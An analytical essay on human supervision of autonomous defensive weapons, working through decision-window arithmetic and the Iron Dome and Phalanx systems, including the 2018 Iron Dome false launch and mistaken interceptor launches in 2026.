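# Human supervision and engagement speed in autonomous defensive weapons

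## What an autonomous defensive weapon does and how long its supervisor has

An autonomous defensive weapon, once its crew has switched it on, can select and engage incoming threats or intruders to protect a place, a vessel or a force. Examples include missile batteries that guard cities, rapid-firing guns that warships use against missiles in the last seconds of their approach, and naval mines triggered by ships with a particular sound. Such weapons are older than the current debate about them. The US Navy's Phalanx gun entered service in 1980, according to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), an article on the law of targeting. At least 89 armed forces have some kind of air-defence system, according to *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of these systems and their accidents.

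Armed forces automate these weapons because an attack leaves little time. A missile that appears over the horizon may arrive in a minute or less, and an unaided gunner cannot find it, aim and fire that fast. The person in charge therefore supervises, approving or stopping shots. Under the US Defense Department's definition, which *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) treats as typical, a weapon that can fire without further input is autonomous even if a supervisor can override it. The difficulty is whether the supervisor can tell a real threat from an airliner, a friendly jet or a fishing boat in the time available, and what protects the airliner if the supervisor cannot.

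### One engagement, from detection to assessment

A warship, for example, defends itself against an incoming missile with radars, a command computer and a launcher that fires interceptors.

The engagement begins when a search radar detects an echo that stands out from the clutter of waves and rain. No person takes part in this step, and a person could not do it faster. The crew influences detection beforehand by deciding where to put the ship, whether to turn the radar on and which sector to cover most closely. They can detect an attack from somewhat farther away by concentrating the radar on the direction they expect it to come from.

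A single radar echo gives little information, so the computer joins successive echoes into a track and works out the object's position, speed, height and course. An operator can compare the track with reports from other ships and radars, and can notice if something about it looks odd.

The computer next classifies the object it is tracking. A weapon's target class is the set of objects it attacks, and their signature is the set of measurable features (speed, path, radar return, sound) by which it recognises them. A target class is narrow when few other things share its signature. Hardly anything except a missile flies a few metres above the sea at twice the speed of sound, while a bomber and an airliner can look much alike on a radar screen. The computer also checks the track against the zones in which the crew may fire, which planners draw up from the flight paths of civil and friendly aircraft.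 Some systems also send a coded radio query, known as identification, friend or foe. The supervisor can contribute most at this step, by consulting the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when to fire), remembering that a scheduled flight left late, or calling the aircraft on the radio, but all of these take time.

When several threats arrive together, the command computer ranks them by rules that people set in advance. A supervisor can in principle reorder the list or remove a threat from it, but few would have the attention to do so with a dozen threats closing in at once.

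A switch sets the weapon to manual or automatic mode. In manual mode, an operator authorises the launch. In automatic mode, the system fires within preset limits without approval for each launch, and the operator can only abort.

After the shot, the radar shows whether the target has broken up or is still coming. Atkinson and Kress, in *Defense Against a Sequence of Aerial Threats*, point out that a defender may get only one attempt at a short-range rocket or mortar bomb, while drones and longer-range missiles can leave time to fire, check the result and fire again. A person can order the second shot or a ceasefire. This check is also the crew's first chance to discover that they have hit the wrong aircraft, perhaps in time to avoid firing on one behind it.

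Phalanx can run this whole sequence without operator input, from searching for a target to checking whether it has been destroyed. People still take part in selecting the target. As Sari describes it, they choose a category, such as fast objects closing on the ship, and the machine finds individual members of it. The supervisor's difficulty arises because people choose the category hours or years before the machine finds a member of it.

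### In the loop, on the loop and out of it

With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only after a person approves that engagement. With a human on the loop, the weapon fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is out of the loop when nobody watches the engagement or nobody could stop it. In practice, this includes a supervisor who is watching but has no time to act, even if the manual describes that supervisor as on the loop.

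Bode and Watts draw the boundaries differently. They rank human involvement on five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the highest, a person deliberates about a specific target before any attack. At the second, the person chooses from a list of targets that a program proposes. At the third, the program chooses the target and the person approves it. At the fourth, the program chooses and the person has a limited time to veto. At the fifth, no person takes part. Bode and Watts count mere approval as on the loop, because at machine speed an approval tends to turn into a veto under time pressure. They have a point, but the simpler definition, which counts any case-by-case approval as in the loop, is more practical for investigators, who can establish from a system's settings whether it needed approval but would find it far harder to establish how much thought went into the approval.

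The United States dislikes the phrase "human control" but shares this worry about empty approvals. It told a UN expert group that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button to approve strikes" exercises little judgement (quoted in Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020, *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*). In the same statement, it added that people can also exercise judgement through automation, by building that judgement into the weapon beforehand.

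These earlier human choices, which include the types of target, the zones, the modes and the rules of engagement, are called prior control. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a trade-off between prior control and real-time control. A planner has hours to think but does not know what will be in the sky, while a supervisor at the console can see what is there but may have no time to think. The paper's example of harmless delegation is the guided torpedo, which carries out a decision that people made before it left the ship. A mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature is harder to classify, because its users described the target less precisely and cannot know which ship will match. The paper also warns against giving the operator an impossible task at the last second, because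 the operator then takes the blame for a fault in the design.

Meaningful human control is the disputed standard that a person must understand, judge and be able to stop a use of force. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, mainly to open a negotiation about what human control should involve. Bode and Watts set three conditions for it. The operator must understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to go wrong, must have an adequate picture of the situation, and must be able to question the machine's choice instead of trusting it by default. The operator must also be able to abort. Governments have not agreed on conditions this specific. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, find that the term still has no universally accepted definition, and a United Nations transcript from 2026 records Turkey's view that references to control do not require constant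 direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

The condition about questioning the machine is hard to meet for psychological reasons. Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the rejection of good output. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, traces both to experience with the system. Operators monitor a system less closely the more reliable they believe it to be, and they learn to ignore it after repeated false alarms. Even an operator who trusts the system to the right degree needs time to work out what is going on when something appears after hours of watching a quiet screen.

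### The decision window

How much time there is can be worked out, at least roughly. The decision window is the time a supervisor has between a usable warning and the last moment at which firing still works. For a missile that flies straight at the defender at constant speed, it depends on five quantities:

- D, the range at which the radar detects the missile
- K, the kill range, meaning the shortest distance at which the defender can accept an interception
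- v, the missile's speed
- u, the interceptor's speed
- R, the system's reaction time, which the equipment needs to establish a track and ready a launch

Start from the end. The interceptor has to meet the missile no closer than K, and it needs K / u seconds to fly there. During those seconds the missile covers a distance of v × K / u. So at the last useful moment of launch the missile is still K + v × K / u away, which is the same as K × (1 + v / u). Between detection and that moment it flies the remaining distance, D − K × (1 + v / u), at speed v. Dividing by v gives the time, and subtracting the system's reaction time leaves what the supervisor can use:

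decision window = (D − K × (1 + v / u)) / v − R

Suppose the radar detects the missile at 25 km, the kill range is 5 km, the interceptor flies at 900 m/s and the system needs 10 seconds. These numbers don't describe any particular weapon.

| Missile speed | Distance of missile at last useful launch | Time from detection to that launch | Decision window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 6.7 km | 61 s | 51 s |
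| 600 m/s | 8.3 km | 28 s | 18 s |
| 900 m/s | 10.0 km | 17 s | 7 s |
| 1,200 m/s | 11.7 km | 11 s | 1 s |

Tripling the missile's speed from 300 to 900 m/s shrinks the supervisor's window by a factor of nearly eight. Rewriting the formula as (D − K) / v − K / u − R shows that only the missile's flight time, (D − K) / v, depends on its speed. That time falls from 67 seconds to 22, while the interceptor's flight and the system's reaction take 15.6 seconds in both cases. The supervisor has the remaining time, which reaches zero at about 1,290 m/s. At that speed, a defender who requires human approval cannot fire in time.

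Doubling the detection range would lengthen the window against the 900 m/s missile from 7 seconds to 34. An interceptor of unlimited speed would add less than 6 seconds, and halving the system's reaction time would add 5. *Missile Defense Problem*, a textbook by Boord and Hoffman, describes how designers of offensive missiles try to shorten the defender's time with speed, with low flight that keeps the missile under the radar's horizon, and with shapes and materials that weaken the echo. Recovering that time is hard, because a radar needs sixteen times the power to double its range against the same target, and four times the height to double its horizon against a low-flying one.

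Their worked example instead calculates where an interceptor would meet the missile if the crew fired as soon as the system had reacted. With detection at about 56 km, a reaction time of 10 seconds and an interceptor travelling at the speed of sound, they would meet 26 km out if the missile also travelled at the speed of sound, and 11 km out if it travelled three times as fast. The distance between the meeting point and the kill range limits how long a supervisor can delay firing.

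Leaving time for a second shot shortens the window for the first. If the crew take another 5 seconds to see the result of the first interception before firing again, the window for the first launch in the illustrative case falls from 51 to 37 seconds against the 300 m/s missile. Against the 900 m/s missile, the crew would have to launch the first shot while the missile was still 29 km away, 4 km beyond the radar's detection range. A supervisor facing the faster missile therefore has only one attempt and 7 seconds to launch it.

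The supervisor has even less time than these figures suggest. Interceptors need time to accelerate, so the last useful launch comes earlier than the formula gives. Before then, the supervisor must do everything from noticing the alarm and reading the display to pressing the key. If four of the slower missiles arrive together and one person looks at each in turn, the 51 seconds become about 13 per missile. However, the formula assumes that the first warning comes from the weapon's own radar. Intelligence or a distant sensor can alert the crew minutes earlier, and that may be the easiest way to give a person more time to think.

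### Three ways of controlling the weapon

If a supervisor may not have time to intervene, other controls are needed as well. Boulanin and colleagues group the options into three kinds of control and conclude that most foreseeable uses need a combination of all three.

Designers and commanders can restrict the weapon's target class, where it operates, how long it stays active and the size of its warhead, and they can build in a mechanism that shuts it down when it leaves those bounds. Targeting incoming munitions raises fewer concerns than targeting types of vehicle that civilians also drive. Boulanin and colleagues caution about relying on signatures alone, because the law protects people and objects according to what they are doing, which can change within moments, and a sensor that measures heat or speed does not register the change.

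Other controls limit the setting in which the weapon operates, to keep out anything it might mistake for a target. A navy can declare an exclusion zone and warn ships and aircraft to stay out, and an army can fence off ground and post signs. This can work well at sea but is seldom possible in a town. Fences and warning signs failed to keep civilians safe from anti-personnel landmines, which most states agreed to ban in 1997.

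The remaining kind is human-machine interaction, which covers supervision, approval, veto, the power to switch the weapon off, the training and display design that let people use those powers effectively, and staffing. Boulanin and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that operating unmanned vehicles safely takes one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. Ten vehicles with one payload each would need 21 people, but militaries often want such machines so that they can use far fewer.

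Analysts disagree about whether the three kinds of control can substitute for one another. Boulanin and colleagues hold that where human reactions are too slow, as when many missiles attack a ship, stricter limits on the weapon and the setting have to compensate. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, reasons similarly about Phalanx and about Iron Dome, Israel's rocket interceptor, whose operator has seconds to decide on a launch. It says both appear to be within the bounds of meaningful human control, since they fire at munitions in fairly controlled surroundings and a person can override them. Bode and Watts disagree. They treat human-machine interaction as the decisive element and argue that decades of air-defence practice have made a token role for the operator look normal. On the arithmetic above, a ship facing a 900 m/s missile has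 no real choice, because seven seconds is too short for the scrutiny Bode and Watts ask for. Their objection is stronger where the crew has more time but leaves the system in automatic mode anyway, or where the same habits carry over to targets that resemble civilian ones. The weapons and incidents discussed below, from rocket interceptors and mines to counterinsurgency, differ on all three kinds of control and are compared on that basis.

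A second formula gives the expected number of wrongful engagements, which are attacks on something that was not a lawful or intended target. The number is N × p, where N is the number of non-targets present while the weapon is active and p is the chance that it mistakes any one of them for a target. If 50 harmless aircraft cross the zone and the system mistakes each with a probability of 1 in 1,000, the expected number is 0.05, or on average one wrongful engagement in twenty such periods. These figures are also illustrative, and would be very different for an empty sea and a crowded town. Limits on the target class lower p, and limits on the setting lower N. A supervisor who catches half of the errors halves the expected number, but the share a supervisor can catch falls towards zero as the decision window closes. The formula still gives the correct average when errors are linked, as they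 often will be. However, a fault that makes the software misread one friendly jet is likely to make it misread the next, so a weapon with a low average can still produce several wrongful engagements in one night.

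## Iron Dome: a launch decision made in seconds

Iron Dome shoots down short-range rockets and artillery shells before they reach Israeli towns, and its crews have a few seconds to approve a launch. The air force placed the first battery near the southern city of Beersheba in April 2011 and intercepted its first rocket days later (Ahronheim, 2018, *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*). A battery consists of a radar, a battle-management computer and three or four launchers, each holding up to 20 interceptors, according to *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS. Each interceptor costs around $50,000.

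Iron Dome ought to be easy for humans to supervise. Few things other than rockets and shells fly in a high, unpowered arc, and none of them carries people, so a mistaken launch should waste money but do little other harm.

### From radar echo to firing plan

Most of the rockets that armed groups fire from Gaza have no guidance. Once the motor burns out, gravity and air resistance determine where the rocket comes down, so the computer can predict the landing point from the rocket's position and speed. Leaving out air resistance, a rocket at height h that climbs at speed w and travels horizontally at speed s stays in the air for another

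t = (w + √(w² + 2 × g × h)) / g

seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²), and lands s × t metres farther on. To take an illustrative case, a rocket 1 km up, climbing at 200 m/s and travelling horizontally at 250 m/s, would land 45 seconds later and 11.3 km away. If the radar measured either speed 1% too high, the prediction would overshoot by about 100 metres.

The computer therefore has to predict an area, which *The Irony of the Iron Dome* (Richemond-Barak and Feinberg, 2016) calls the polygon. Further radar measurements shrink the polygon, but waiting for them uses up part of the crew's decision window.

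If a rocket threatens a protected area, the computer marks it in red. If it is heading for empty ground, the computer recommends that the crew not fire, according to AFCEA's *Iron Dome and the Next Anti-Missile Weapon*. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg count only 960 of about 4,500 rockets in the 2014 Gaza war as heading for populated areas, so nearly four in five didn't need to be intercepted.

For each rocket that threatens a town, the computer evaluates more than 800 possible interceptions within a few seconds, according to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*. It selects the best combination of interceptor, launcher and meeting point, aiming to destroy the rocket outside the protected areas while respecting no-fire zones, limiting damage on the ground and keeping clear of friendly aircraft. It then shows the operator the highest-ranked plan, and firing starts as soon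 as the operator approves.

The operator can choose another of the suggested plans, or override them all and order a particular launcher to fire. Crews sometimes send more than one interceptor at a rocket to improve the odds, according to Israel Defense's *The Dome vs. the Qassam*. They cannot change much else in the time available. Others have already decided where the battery stands, which areas it protects and how sensitive its detection settings are. When Israeli towns within 4.5 km of Gaza asked Israel's Supreme Court to order an Iron Dome deployment near them, the court left that choice to the government and the military in 2011.

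### Fourteen seconds over Eilat

Lt. Dima Kisilov, then 23, described one launch decision in *Trigger fingers*, a set of interviews that the Israeli news site Ynet published in April 2017. At about 11 pm one night that February, he was commanding a shift at the Iron Dome battery near the resort of Eilat, with another soldier, a technician and two trainees. Intelligence had given them no particular warning. Four targets from Egypt's Sinai Peninsula appeared on the screen. Kisilov recognised a barrage and asked the technician, who was getting slightly different data, what he saw. When the technician agreed that it was a threat to Eilat, Kisilov ordered the interception. The process took 14 seconds. He said the limit for such a rocket was 15 seconds and that officers usually have less.

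When Ynet asked whether the system did the work for him, Kisilov replied that "there's no such thing as auto-pilot". He said the crew must decide whether an object is a rocket, since the radar also picks up birds and clouds, and whether it threatens Israelis or belongs to the fighting inside Sinai. During training, instructors refused to tell him whether his decisions were right, because in a real attack he would have nobody to consult.

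*Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch's 2012 report on autonomous weapons, was more critical, arguing that the people operating systems like Iron Dome merely accept or override the computer's plan within seconds. The Jerusalem Post's *Is Israel's Iron Dome the precursor to futuristic 'killer robots'?* quotes the group's view that "technology is moving in the direction" of fully autonomous weapons.

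Kisilov's account supports both sides. He did more than press a key, because he compared two sets of data and considered a specific alternative, a stray rocket from a war between other parties. But he could only accept, change or refuse the plan, and he was applying orders that others had written. He also made a single decision about the whole barrage, since judging the four rockets one by one would have left him under four seconds for each. The engagement succeeded and the army was happy to have him talk about it, so his account is weak evidence of what crews do when the plan is wrong.

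Lapidot (2016), in the newspaper *Israel Hayom*, reports that a person has to press Iron Dome's launch button and that only one of the hundreds of interceptions in the 2014 war later turned out to be unnecessary. Israeli defence officials took this as proof that they had been right to reject full automation. I don't think the number is enough to show that, because nobody ran the system without human approval for comparison.

 

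Almost everything that arcs towards a town during a war is also a hostile rocket, so an officer who approved every plan without looking would have had nearly the same record. A better measure would be how many plans crews reject and how often they are right to, but the officials did not give those figures.

Crews in the later wars with Iran describe a larger organisation supporting the same decision, still made in seconds. In June 2025, five soldiers worked shifts of about three and a half hours in a battery's control trailer, according to Ynet's *‘Failures happen, you can’t stop’*. A battery commander, Maj. L., said that she staffed shifts according to whether intelligence pointed to drones or rockets, and that crews had rehearsed an Iranian attack in simulators. Early in 2026 another commander, Maj. N., said in Ynet's *Vigilant to threat from Iran* that her battery was sending people home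 when it could, to keep them alert. These measures address the difficulty of staying ready when a quiet screen can suddenly fill, but they don't give crews more time to decide.

By March 2026 some of the scrutiny had moved to the time between attacks. Col. L., chief of staff of Israel's air-defence systems, told The Jerusalem Post that 25 engineers at a time were analysing every volley, including the successful interceptions, and that investigations which took days in 2025 now took minutes. At that pace, they can correct a bad setting before the next volley, but not in time to affect the launch that revealed it.

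### Is there an automatic mode?

The public evidence points to human approval for each engagement, which Kisilov, Lapidot and Defense Update all describe. Other accounts seem to conflict with this. Israel Defense attributes the "lion's share" of the interception process to automation, and Tal Mimran, an international lawyer at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, told AFCEA that Iron Dome is "the closest system you have to real automation". Richemond-Barak and Feinberg classify the system as autonomous.

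Separating the steps of an engagement resolves most of this conflict. Iron Dome automates detection, tracking, sorting and planning, but a person releases the interceptor. Under the US definition, a system that always needs a person to release the weapon is not autonomous.

It is unclear whether a crew can switch off the release. Israel has that option in Arrow, its system against long-range missiles. Manara Magazine's *Iran-Israel Conflict Raises Questions on Effectiveness of AI-Integrated Air Defence Systems* reports that Arrow's control centre supports both manual and fully automated modes. There is no comparable public documentation for Iron Dome, so the option may not exist, or the army may be keeping it secret.

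It is also unclear how much a single approval covers. Missile-defence analyst Uzi Rubin told Reuters, in *Israel’s Iron Dome*, that a launcher can fire all 20 of its interceptors in about 10 seconds. If one key press can release a salvo against a whole barrage, a human is formally in the loop but may have looked closely at only one or two targets.

### The false launch of 25 March 2018

On the night of 25 March 2018, Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, was holding a large live-fire exercise. No rockets were fired, but Iron Dome's radar picked up heavy machine-gun fire and the computer classified it as rockets heading for Zikim, an Israeli community near the border. The mistake was understandable, because bullets also follow a ballistic path. The crew approved the launch, and interceptors went up one after another. Sirens sounded in Ashkelon, Sderot and the surrounding districts, and thousands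 of people ran for shelter.

Reports differ on the number of interceptors fired. Ahronheim gives ten, costing nearly half a million dollars, while Gross, in *$1 million worth of Iron Dome missiles fired at nothing*, gives about 20. Residents' videos showed close to a dozen launches, which favours the lower figure.

Brig. Gen. Zvika Haimovich, who headed Israel's air defences, presented the findings the next day. Zitun, in *Iron Dome system triggered due to 'system oversensitivity'*, quotes him as saying, "There was system oversensitivity, and we had five seconds to decide." The time was so short because the range was only five kilometres. The air force had raised the system's sensitivity because it expected unrest at demonstrations in Gaza over the following weeks. Haimovich said the battery commander had acted properly and the inquiry had found no human or technical error.

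Supervision added very little that night. The commander had five seconds to decide, and the display used the same radar data that had misled the computer. Standing policy also favoured firing. Haimovich said that the air force treats anything launched from the ground towards Israel as a threat, and that he "did not care at the time" whether it was a mortar, a rocket or a heavy machine gun. A supervisor following that policy had no reason to ask what had been fired, which was the one question that would have prevented the launch.

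Cost was also a reason to approve launches. If a commander values the loss from one rocket hitting a home at $10 million, an illustrative figure, then launching half a million dollars' worth of interceptors is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real rocket exceeds 5%. Approving a doubtful plan is reasonable on those terms, but a commander who approves every doubtful plan does not filter out errors.

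The finding of no human error is hard to accept as it stands. People chose the sensitivity, knowing that a higher setting would produce more false alarms, and Haimovich spoke of a constant tension between the two. They had days to think about it, while the battery commander had five seconds. Their choice may have been sensible, but it was the human decision that mattered most.

About two hours after the launches, an Israeli tank fired at two Hamas observation posts in northern Gaza, although the army had already announced that there had been no rocket attack. The army said it took any fire towards Israel seriously, and Gross suggests that it may have wrongly believed the exercise was aimed at Israel. This was the more dangerous decision of the night, because people could have been in the posts, and the soldiers who made it were not short of time.

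In a later false alarm, machine-gun fire from Gaza again set off the sirens in Sderot, but Iron Dome did not fire. The army attributed this to its interception protocol, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF opens probe after rocket alarms ‘unnecessarily’ sound in Sderot, border towns*. One day earlier, a crew had launched two interceptors at what they took for a drone. An inquiry praised their "correct operational judgment", although it remained unclear whether there had been a drone.

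### Interception rates and deaths per rocket

Israel usually reports Iron Dome's performance as a percentage, such as 84% for the 2012 Gaza war and about 90% for 2014. Daniel Gold, who founded the programme, claimed 96% in an interview published in The Week as *'Iron Dome had 96 pc success'* (2023). Yuval Steinitz, chairman of Rafael, the company that makes the system, has since claimed close to 99% against 40,000 rockets, according to Daily Alert, a news digest.

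These rates leave out rockets that the crew chose to ignore. In 2012 Iron Dome intercepted 421 rockets, 28% of the 1,506 fired but 88% of the 479 heading for populated areas. The 88% figure is the more sensible measure, because firing interceptors at rockets bound for empty fields would waste them, but it depends on the military's own judgement of which rockets were dangerous.

For 2014, Richemond-Barak and Feinberg list 735 interceptions and 960 rockets heading for populated areas, and say that dividing the first number by the second gives 91.3%, but the result is 77%. Some of the 960 may have been rockets that no battery was in a position to engage, in which case 91% is the interception rate for rockets Iron Dome fired at and 77% is the rate for all rockets heading for populated areas.

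Outsiders have trouble checking either figure. Israel generally stopped its media from publishing where rockets landed, to avoid helping Hamas correct its aim, and both sides had reasons to skew the counts. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg consider scholars' 2013 challenge to the official rates refuted, but expect a more accurate picture to emerge as the data become public.

Deaths are harder to misreport than interceptions. In 2017, Ynet presented Haimovich with its own figures for rockets fired per death. The table shows them beside the ratio calculated from the counts in Richemond-Barak and Feinberg's appendix.

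| War | Iron Dome in use | Rockets fired | Rockets per day | Rockets heading for populated areas | Rockets per death (Ynet) | Rockets per Israeli civilian killed by a rocket (Richemond-Barak and Feinberg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon 2006 | No | 4,200 | 127 | 907 | 90 | 95 |
| Gaza 2008–09 | No | 660 | 30 | 198 | 110 | 165 |
| Gaza 2012 | Yes | 1,506 | 188 | 479 | 250 | 377 |
| Gaza 2014 | Yes | 4,500 | 90 | 960 | 750 | 2,250 |

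The text of the article gives 220 for 2008–09 and 301 for 2012, which implies three and five deaths, but the appendix lists four in each war. The gap is wider for 2014 because the 2,250 counts only the two people killed by rockets. It leaves out those killed by mortar bombs, which are smaller, fly for less time and are harder to intercept. Dividing 4,500 by all six civilian deaths in the appendix gives Ynet's 750, which is a fairer measure of how well the system protects people because it includes mortar deaths.

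Both series rise steeply after Iron Dome arrives, but the system is not the only cause. Hamas's rockets also became less accurate, with about 30% heading for populated areas in 2008–09 and 21% in 2014. A rough estimate can allow for this by counting only the rockets that headed for populated areas. One Israeli civilian died for every 21 such rockets in 2006 and for every 50 in 2008–09. At those rates, the 735 interceptions of 2014 prevented roughly 15 to 36 deaths. The estimate is based on only a few deaths and on different rockets, and it ignores changes in sirens and shelters. Even so, a narrow target class and quick approval seem to have saved a good number of Israeli lives.

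Haimovich worried that success would make people careless. During the 2014 war he met a family strolling in Ashkelon an hour after a rocket fell there. The father told him they were safe and pointed at the Iron Dome battery.

### Does it invite larger barrages?

Richemond-Barak and Feinberg argue that Iron Dome changes how the attacker behaves. When most rockets fail, each one is worth less, so Hamas fired more. The daily average was 30 in 2008–09, 188 in 2012 and 90 in 2014. Hamas also fired salvos of 10 to 15 rockets at one place to overwhelm the defence, and used lower trajectories that left less time for an interception. It extended the range of its rockets until most Israelis lived under threat, and put more effort into tunnels.

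The obvious objection is that Hamas had more and better rockets by then. The paper argues that supply alone cannot explain how Hamas chose to use them, because it never came close to running out in any of the wars. It also cites anonymous Israeli security experts. The evidence is suggestive but weak. It compares two wars with Iron Dome against one without, and Hezbollah fired 127 rockets a day from Lebanon in 2006, when Israel had no Iron Dome. The paper concedes that nobody can isolate Iron Dome's effect, but still favours the system, on the grounds that it is better to have more civilians at risk than more civilians dead.

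Their claim that Iron Dome also saves Palestinian lives is weaker. They reason that a government whose towns are safe feels less pressure to bomb launch sites or invade, and Israel did fight the 2012 war without a ground offensive. But their main measure is Palestinian civilian deaths per rocket fired, which falls whenever Hamas fires more rockets, even if no fewer people die. Palestinian civilian deaths per day rose from 17 in 2008–09 to an average of 24 across the two wars with Iron Dome. They attribute the rise largely to ground campaigns, and the one in 2014 was aimed mostly at tunnels. That may be right, but there is still little evidence that Iron Dome benefits Palestinians.

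Barrages kept growing, which can leave crews less time for each decision. Militants launched as many as 130 rockets in a single attack in 2021, according to Joanna van der Merwe's analysis for CEPA, a think tank. Hamas fired several thousand at the start of its attack in October 2023. If a fifth of a 130-rocket barrage headed for towns, as in 2014, and all the rockets arrived together, crews would have 26 plans to approve. Three batteries sharing the work would have less than two seconds for each plan, even with Kisilov's full 15 seconds.

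People make such choices beforehand. Haimovich said that in a war with Hezbollah he would protect dense cities and important sites before open areas. Arrow crews already work this way. Their battalion commander told Ohana in *'There are nights we'll never forget'* that political and military leaders decide which areas come first and that these orders change hourly.

### Debris and stray interceptors

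An interception leaves wreckage, and an interceptor that follows the wrong object can still explode over people. Iron Dome's software plans interceptions outside the protected areas where possible, but people may live there too.

Israel's forces reported a run of mistaken launches in the summer of 2026:

- On 28 July an interceptor went up against Israeli artillery fire aimed at Lebanon, according to Israel National News' *Interceptor mistakenly launched in response to IDF artillery fire* (2026).
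- On 5 August Iron Dome fired at an Israeli shell over southern Lebanon, according to the Russian-language site NEWSru.co.il (2026). The army reported no injuries.
- On 5 September an interceptor targeted Israeli gunfire inside Gaza. NEWSru.co.il identifies the system as Iron Dome.
- On 25 September the army blamed a false identification for another launch over southern Lebanon, as Israel National News reported.

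In three of these four cases, the "threat" came from Israel's own guns. The most likely explanation is that Israeli troops were now firing from inside Gaza and Lebanon, where in earlier years nearly everything on a ballistic path was hostile. A friendly shell has much the same signature as an enemy one, and its launch point no longer shows which it is. In terms of the earlier formula for wrongful engagements, the number of non-targets in the sky had risen, and the chance of mistaking each one for a target probably had too.

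The September launch over Gaza hurt people, although the army's first statement said that there were no injuries (Fabian, 2026, *IDF says it mistakenly launched interceptor missile in response to Israeli gunfire*). Local medical sources told the Spanish news agency EFE, which saw an explosion over Gaza City, that debris had wounded nine people (ABC Color, 2026, *Nueve gazatíes heridos por un interceptor israelí*). The debris fell on an area where displaced families were living, and the army confirmed to EFE that the interceptor had struck its target above the city. EFE's account is more credible because it names the neighbourhood and the Palestinian Red Crescent treated some of the wounded in its field hospital. Richemond-Barak and Feinberg described systems like Iron Dome as non-lethal and argued that they should not count as weapons, a position that is harder to maintain after a mistaken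 launch wounded nine people.

In a deadlier case, still unresolved, a blast at a beauty salon in Beit Awa in the West Bank killed four Palestinian women on 18 March 2026, during the war with Iran. Palestinian officials who visited the site blamed an Israeli interceptor, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Israeli military blamed an Iranian cluster munition, The Jerusalem Post reported. Arab News' *West Bank death toll rises to four after Iran missile fire* (2026) reported that the Palestinian authorities could not confirm either version. If it was an interceptor, nobody has established that it came from Iron Dome, since Israel was using several systems that week.

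Iron Dome's role in such wars has grown. Israel has used it to hit the falling remains of missiles that Arrow had already intercepted, according to Janes. The New Arab describes reports from late March 2026 that Israel was relying on Iron Dome against some Iranian missiles to save Arrow interceptors. Shooting at fragments can protect the people below, but it also creates more fragments. Most Israelis have a shelter to run to, but almost no Palestinians in the West Bank do. An Israeli security official complained that damage from falling shrapnel within Israel was "hardly being counted at all", according to All Israel News' *Understanding the interception failures in Arad & Dimona*.

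## Phalanx: a ship's gun that can fire without approval

Unlike an Iron Dome crew, which must approve every interceptor launch, a warship's crew can switch its Phalanx gun to automatic mode and let it fire without approval. This makes Phalanx the clearest working example of a human on the loop. Its rounds have hit friendly ships and shot down a friendly aircraft, but sailors have also died on ships whose crews had not switched it on.

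Navies began to want guns like Phalanx after Egyptian missile boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat in 1967. Until then, designers had built ships' air defences mainly to stop aircraft, according to Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (2021). By 2017, Phalanx's makers had built 850 of the guns for 24 countries.

### How the gun finds and hits a missile

The mount carries a search radar, a tracking radar and a 20 mm cannon. The cannon holds 1,550 rounds and fires 4,500 a minute, or 75 a second, at missiles and aircraft, according to the U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021). At that rate, it would run out of ammunition after about 21 seconds of firing.

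The gun corrects its own aim. Its radar follows the incoming missile and the outgoing rounds at the same time. The computer measures the gap between them and moves the barrels to close it. Engineers call this closed-loop spotting. A human gunner could not keep up, because the gun makes every correction within a burst that lasts a few seconds.

Watts and Bode give the distances at which each step happens in automatic mode. The table adds the time left before impact for missiles flying at 270 m/s, roughly the speed of the French Exocet, and at 900 m/s.

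| Step | Distance from ship | Time left at 270 m/s | Time left at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search radar finds the missile and the software starts a track | 10 miles (16 km) | 60 s | 18 s |
| Tracking radar locks on | 5 miles (8 km) | 30 s | 9 s |
| Gun opens fire | 2 miles (3.2 km) | 12 s | 4 s |

A supervisor has 48 seconds to veto the engagement before the gun opens fire on the slower missile, and 14 seconds for the faster one. The gun can rank six threats at once, according to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, but if it had to fire for the full 12 seconds at each slower missile, it would run out of ammunition partway through the second one.

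Industry sources quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* said that a crew can program the gun, in any mode, to look only for certain objects, such as those moving at the speed of a rocket. Heading also matters, because an object on course to hit the ship stays on nearly the same bearing as it gets closer, while the bearing of one that will pass well clear drifts to one side.

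These tests exclude birds, slow boats and aircraft that are flying away. They are much less likely to exclude a friendly jet coming in low and fast, because it can match an Exocet in speed and heading. They also check only the target, not whether a friendly ship is in the line of fire.

The crew controls the gun from a panel near the mount or another in the combat information centre, where officers follow the radar picture and run the ship's defence. In manual mode, the computer recommends firing and the operator fires. Besides manual and automatic modes, the gun has a standby mode, in which it will not fire.

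The version that entered service in 1999 can also engage helicopters and small boats. It has a thermal camera so that operators can identify these targets by eye before firing. Its designers could add this human check because the targets are slow.

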